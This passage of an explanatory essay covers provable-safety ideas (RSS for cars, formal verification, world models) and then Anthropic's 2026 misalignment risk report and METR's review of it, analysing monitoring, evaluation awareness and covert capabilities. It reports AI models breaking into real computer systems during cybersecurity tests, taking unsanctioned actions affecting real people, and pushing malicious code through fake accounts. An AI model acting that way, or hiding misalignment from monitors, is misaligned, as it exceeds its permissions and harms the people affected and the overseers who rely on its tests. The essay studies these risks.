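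The essay originally claimed that if all cars followed the rules, they would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". A critic called this obviously false, because the road might be more slippery than the car's software estimated, or the software might misread the road's layout even though the sensors worked. The critic added that RSS provably prevents accidents only in a toy world, where pedestrians also behave as its rules assume.

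The essay's author replied that RSS does restrict how the car drives around pedestrians. For example, near someone who has priority, the car must always be able to react and brake without coming within 50 centimetres of them. The author considered slippery roads a matter for the ordinary engineering analysis on which the guarantee would build, but accepted that the sentence was wrong, changed "have" to "cause", and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car, for other illegal acts, and for lightning and meteors.

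Changing the verb changed the specification from whether accidents happen to who is to blame for them. If a child runs out from behind a van and a car obeying every rule hits and injures her, the car has still met the new specification. The author defends this standard by arguing that no driver can rule out such accidents and still get anywhere. If a system were safe only when nothing bad could ever happen around it, the only safe AI would be a dictator with control over everything.

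That is a reasonable standard for a car, and people apply a similar one to human drivers. But blame is hard to define formally. Another commenter asked who causes a crash on an icy road that the city should have salted. Readers may also take "provably safe" to mean that nobody will get hurt, which RSS does not prove.

One commenter and the author also disagreed about the program that blocks unsafe actions. The commenter predicted that it would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The author thought most of the rules were simple enough to check, because they mainly limit speed and distance. The warehouse robot has the same trade-off, since it has to drive at less than half its speed for its guarantee to cover wet floors.

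The computer scientist Tom Dietterich made the most general objection. A car has to detect situations its designers never anticipated in order to drive cautiously in them, and he believes that nobody can guarantee this. He concluded that safety in an open world cannot be proved. He suggested the term "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. The author agreed and added "Modulo Assumptions" to the essay's title.

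### What cheap proofs change

When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper, proving that a large program met its specification took experts enormous effort. AI has made this much easier. In a second talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI that wrote both a program and its proof succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark's team was using this approach to build a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

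AI agents have since written computer-checked proofs of two famous results in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the work in 24 days and exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

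These results make it hard to argue that proofs about complex software will remain too laborious. But a theorem about numbers or groups needs no world model, and its specification is usually short. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician can check that the formal version has the same meaning, and a small program can check the proof. Someone who wants to rely on the proof about the robot also has to check that the real floor matches the world model.

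Faster proofs can still reduce doubts about the model indirectly. Engineers may prove the robot safe only on a dry floor if each proof takes months. If it takes minutes, they can try many kinds of floor and many combinations of sensor failures, and find out which assumptions the result needs. They can also repeat the proof whenever the warehouse changes, and extend it to the connecting code, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs. To test a specification, they can try to prove statements that should follow from it. If somebody thinks of fire exits, for example, they can try to prove that the robot never blocks one, and the failed proof would expose the gap in the specification.

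In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used tool for testing software, argues that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because people would still need to be convinced that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time analysing the threats directly. He also says that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Tegmark and Omohundro expect to avoid that difficulty by having AI turn what a network has learned into an ordinary program that people can verify. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such programs would perform as well as neural networks on the tasks where networks are strongest.

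Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is their best argument. A tester who drives the robot around a dry warehouse for a year may never notice that its safety depends on the floor being dry. An engineer who has to write down how well the brakes work has a reason to pour some water on the floor and measure. Writing the assumption down gives people something specific to check, though it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true.

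They also expect AI to help with specifications, for example by finding situations where two proposed versions give different verdicts. Finally, they argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is less convincing, because an AI might have an accurate model that no person could understand or audit. It would also need to predict the results of only one harmful plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover all of them.

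For a robot among people, or an AI that gives advice, the world model and the specification are therefore likely to remain the main sources of doubt, however easy proofs become to produce. Easy access to proofs will help most where the model and the specification can both be simple. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with such tasks, for example a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials. Even that specification is incomplete, because a computer that meets it will let in a thief who has talked an employee into revealing a password.

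## Anthropic's 2026 risk report and METR's review of it

Nobody has a formal proof that a frontier language model is safe, so developers argue for safety from tests, experience and monitoring. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument about the company's models as of 15 July, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in those models was low. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, published its assessment of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

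These verdicts are compatible, because a model can be misaligned without being able to cause a catastrophe. A bank that barely checked a new clerk's references can still be right that she won't empty the vault, because she doesn't know the combination. The verdicts also require different amounts of evidence. A best guess only has to be more plausible than the alternatives, while confidently ruling out a problem takes checks that would probably have revealed it if it were there.

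### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic counts a model's computation as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable, for example because it was unethical or illegal. Honest mistakes don't count. The argument mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. It covers eight ways these models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, tampering with the training data of later models or copying themselves to outside computers.

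The report distinguishes *known* misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists, from *unknown* misalignment. It also distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour in many situations, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in conditions so narrow that tests could miss it. The risk from each kind is the probability that it exists, times the harm expected if it does, times the share of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent.

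| Ground | Anthropic's claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to undermine oversight on purpose | In tests, they were poor at reasoning without writing it down and at concealing their actions |
| Alignment | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehaviour seen so far looks like overeager pursuit of a task, not of a hidden goal |
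| Alignment | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, training experiments and an assessment of the new models |
| Alignment and capability | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the same evidence, and the number of difficult steps a model would have to get right |
| Safeguards | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, and somewhat likely to prevent it from unknown pervasive misalignment | A model would probably need several attempts, and monitoring would probably catch one |

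Anthropic also claims that its eight pathways cover the threats well enough and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

The claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" has four supporting arguments. None of them goes further than "unlikely" by itself:

- Anthropic has seen no severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways.
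- When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the misbehaviour was easy to notice. Anthropic became less confident in this argument after July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- The training of the new models probably did not produce misalignment that stayed out of sight until they were in use.
- The alignment assessment, a series of tests and audits of the new models, did not reveal any.

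These four moderately good arguments all depend to some extent on misalignment being visible, so they would all become weaker if the models could hide it. Their combined case would be stronger if each would fail for a different reason. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of the other claims would also fail if the models had strong covert capabilities.

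Mowshowitz also objects to the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, Anthropic's tests have already missed it, which is a reason to expect the other safeguards to work less well than usual. This is a good objection, because people need these safeguards when the developer is already badly wrong about the model, and the chance that the safeguards work has to be estimated for that situation.

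Anthropic has changed both its argument and its risk rating. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the company's models in the summer of 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) began with expectations based on earlier models, then turned to the alignment assessment. The August edition begins with the limits on covert capabilities. It also raises the rating to "low", citing recent security incidents, although Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz leans towards "medium", but points out that none of these ratings seems to be strictly defined.

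### What a clean test result is worth

Much of the evidence for alignment comes from searches for misalignment that found none. Such a search is stronger evidence the more likely it was to find misalignment if it existed.

Suppose that 20% of the models trained in a certain way are misaligned. A safety test catches 60% of the misaligned ones and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 models, 20 are misaligned, and the test catches 12 of them. The other 8 pass, and so do all 80 aligned models. Of the 88 models with a clean result, 8 are therefore misaligned:

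(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.88 ≈ 9%

The clean result is evidence against misalignment, since it more than halves its probability. But a developer who reports it as "we tested the model and it is aligned" leaves out the remaining 9% chance that the model is misaligned.

How much a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment depends heavily on the catch rate. If the test caught 90% of misaligned models, a clean result would lower the probability from 20% to about 2%, but if it caught only 10%, the probability would still be about 18%. When a model behaves better because it is aware of being tested, the real catch rate is lower than the measured one, so the probability after a clean result stays closer to 20%.

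A second test helps only if it can catch models that the first one missed. If it catches 60% of the remaining eight, the probability falls to about 4%. If it always misses the same eight, the probability stays at 9% however many times the developer repeats the test.

The catch rate is also hard to determine. Developers can measure it only on models they already know to be misaligned, usually because they trained them to be. Models that became misaligned by accident may be easier or harder to catch. Cooney and colleagues found a similar problem with lie detectors.

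### Four break-ins and a wider search

Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how a negative finding can mislead. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

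According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

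The wider search is much better evidence that there were no other incidents, partly because it found all four cases Anthropic already knew about. But four is a small sample, and a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they don't show how well the search would find a different kind of incident.

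The cause of the incidents was also disputed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not what they did there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

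In another test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had reported this on 4 August, but Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published the risk report. Anthropic published its assessment of them on 23 October, three days after METR's review, so neither the risk report nor the review could include it.

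Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. The test results are the same either way, but an improvement caused by training should also appear in ordinary use, while one caused by awareness may not.

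### Why METR agreed about the risk

Jurkovic and colleagues accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of one part of the argument, the models' limited capabilities, and not because of alignment training or safeguards.

The earlier example shows how this is possible. Suppose a model has passed the test, which leaves a 9% chance that it is misaligned, and a misaligned model of its ability would have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then about one in 11,000. An inspector could reasonably call that low and still insist that nobody had ruled out misalignment. Now suppose a more capable model passes the same test, which again leaves a 9% chance of misalignment, but it would have a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe if misaligned. The risk is then about one in 110, even though the evidence about alignment is just as good. These figures are invented,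 and neither Anthropic nor METR has measured the real ones.

Safeguards, one of the three grounds for low risk, might make up the difference. But METR read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, since describing a monitoring system's weaknesses in public could make them worse.

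Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. "Low" may be the correct rating for the July models, but if the same methods would also have rated more dangerous models "low", the rating alone is weak evidence that the risk is low. METR therefore based its agreement with the rating on the limits of what the models could do.

METR (2026) had already raised this concern in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, and thought that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the assessment.

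Anthropic seems not to have published a reply to the October review, but it had already admitted several of the same doubts in its risk report. It acknowledged, among other limitations, that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that awareness of being evaluated might be more common than it thinks. The remaining disagreement is about how much these doubts should reduce confidence in the argument. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

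Anthropic also included Claude's review of the argument. A model's assurance that it is aligned would be weak evidence, but people can check a specific criticism. Claude raised the concern that training might have fitted the models to the alignment assessment, in which case good results would show less about how they behave elsewhere. Mowshowitz has the same concern.

### What outsiders could check

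METR's agreement is limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report, so they did not independently check the experiments behind it. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. Still, a developer with a veto can block a critical review, so the absence of critical reviews is poor evidence that reviewers have no criticisms.

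Anthropic has since offered METR better terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes a 15 October announcement that six people from METR would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic would not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis.

Giving METR more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outside readers therefore have to decide whether to trust METR's judgment of evidence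 they can't see.

The same investigation gives a rare view of the difference between what a developer publishes and what it believes. Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold at the point where automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

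The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition. But it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure Anthropic was. Somebody who read only the public version could know which side of the threshold Anthropic favoured without knowing that Anthropic might well be wrong. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

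In its May review, METR (2026) had also found that the February report did not adequately support its corresponding conclusion about automated research.

### What would lapse with a stronger model

The dispute involves four claims, and a more capable model would affect each of them differently.

| Claim | Position for the July models | Effect of a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| The models are aligned | Anthropic accepts that they have some misalignment and thinks severe hidden misalignment is unlikely; METR doesn't think the report rules it out | The new model may or may not be aligned, and needs evidence of its own |
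| The models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe | METR's main reason for agreeing that the risk is low | Lapses once a model is capable enough, however well earlier models behaved |
| Anthropic believes the risk is low | Anthropic states this and lists its doubts | Anthropic may still believe it about July, but has to judge the new model afresh |
| Outsiders can confirm that the risk is low | METR agrees as a best guess, and the public mostly relies on METR | Lapses with the capability claim unless outsiders get better evidence of alignment or safeguards |

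A stronger model would make the verdict on the July models out of date, but not wrong. In the same way, a good reference from the clerk's first job wouldn't settle whether to give her the combination.

The limit on capability was also hard to measure, even for Mythos 5. Before the model's release, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but had too few difficult tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement relied partly on information from Anthropic, and METR wrote that it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident. The tests measured research ability, which is only part of what a model would need to cause a catastrophe or hide its intentions.

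By September, METR (2026) was assessing a newer model, Mythos 5.1, mainly using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, along with a few tests of its own. Anthropic's evidence that the July models were poor at reasoning without writing it down does not apply to the later Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at reasoning this way.

In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a verdict that depends on low capability goes out of date sooner. If a model could cause a catastrophe, Anthropic would have to rely on its evidence about alignment and safeguards, and METR had the least confidence in those two parts of the argument.
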